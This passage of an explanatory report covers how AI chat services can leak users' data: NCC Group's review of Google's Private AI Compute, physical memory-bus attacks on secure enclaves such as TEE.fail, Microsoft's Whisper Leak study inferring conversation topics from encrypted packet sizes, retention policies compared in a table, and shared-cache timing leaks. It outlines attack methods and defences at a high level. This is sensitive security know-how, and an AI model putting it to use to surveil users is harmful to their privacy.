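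Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for features on its Pixel phones. NCC Group reviewed this system too and found a timing leak in the relay that could help identify users under some conditions, which it rated as low risk. It also found flaws in the attestation system that could have disrupted the service. NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk to users' data unless Google as an organization decided to expose that data. The hardware can stop a dishonest employee but offers less protection against the company that designs, builds and runs the system, which is close to the lesson of the ChatGPT case.

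### Attacks on protected memory

The company that runs an enclave also has physical access to it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks that exploit this access: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for TEE.fail.

Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt protected memory, but identical data written to the same location encrypts the same way each time. Someone who can watch or alter memory traffic can exploit that repetition. TEE.fail reports recovering the secret keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker's machine pass as a genuine enclave. It also shows that the weakness undermines attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics chips, because these depend on an enclave in the main processor.

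The chipmakers replied that they don't claim their products can withstand this kind of physical attack, and they announced no complete fix at the time. Intel once used stronger memory encryption that detected such tampering, but it worked only for small enclaves and slowed them down. Customers therefore have to rely on locked data centres, which keep out strangers but not the operator. None of the three attacks targeted Apple's chips. Apple photographs its servers' parts in high resolution, seals the machines and fits them with a switch that detects tampering, but these measures mainly defend against people outside the company.

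### What encrypted replies reveal

Someone watching the network can learn about a conversation without access to the server. Chatbots usually send a reply a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft recorded these patterns for 28 language models and trained software to recognize conversations about a chosen topic, such as whether money laundering is legal.

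The software distinguished that topic from ordinary questions almost perfectly for many of the models. In a harder setting, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, it could still avoid false alarms for many models, but it then missed most of the relevant conversations. An internet provider, or Bob's employer if he used the office network, could use the method to find out who was asking about a particular illness, without reading their messages.

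OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI responded by protecting their services. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a reply so that its size reveals less about the words. Microsoft judged that this made the attack no longer a practical risk to its own service. McDonald and Bar Or also tested sending several words together and adding fake packets. Each method reduced the leak, but none eliminated it. Sending the whole reply at once, padded to a fixed length, would hide more, but users would wait longer.

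Neither a deletion policy nor a secure enclave prevents this leak, because the watcher makes the record while the session is still going on.

### Where a secret can survive

The table compares three ways of promising to forget. The column for Private Cloud Compute follows Apple's 2024 design.

| Where data can survive | ChatGPT's deletion policy | Zero-retention API | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
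| Working memory and caches | not covered | not covered | erased after the request |
| Logs and transcripts | deleted within 30 days, with exceptions | never written | no request contents |
| Memory files | need deleting separately | under the customer's control | none on the server |
| Abuse-monitoring copies | may stay longer for security reasons | no logged copies | none |
| Training data | depends on the user's settings | not used by default | not used |
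| Questioner's own notes | not covered | not covered | not covered |

To save time, a provider may cache the results of processing a piece of text in case someone sends it again. If customers share that cache, an unusually fast reply can reveal that another customer recently sent the same text. Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford found such sharing at several providers in 2025, and some of those providers changed their systems after learning of it.

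The gap between a zero-retention agreement and Apple's design is wider than it looks in the table, because a customer has to trust OpenAI not to write logs, whereas Apple's phones check which software a server runs. The drawback of Apple's design is that the server keeps no conversations, so nobody can go back through them to investigate abuse or find out why a model leaked a secret.

The last row matters more for an intermediary than for Apple, because iPhone users ask about their own data, whereas an intermediary may send Bob a reply about Alice's document. Bob can save or remember that reply. Even if the server erases every trace of the document, he can still compare today's answer with last week's.
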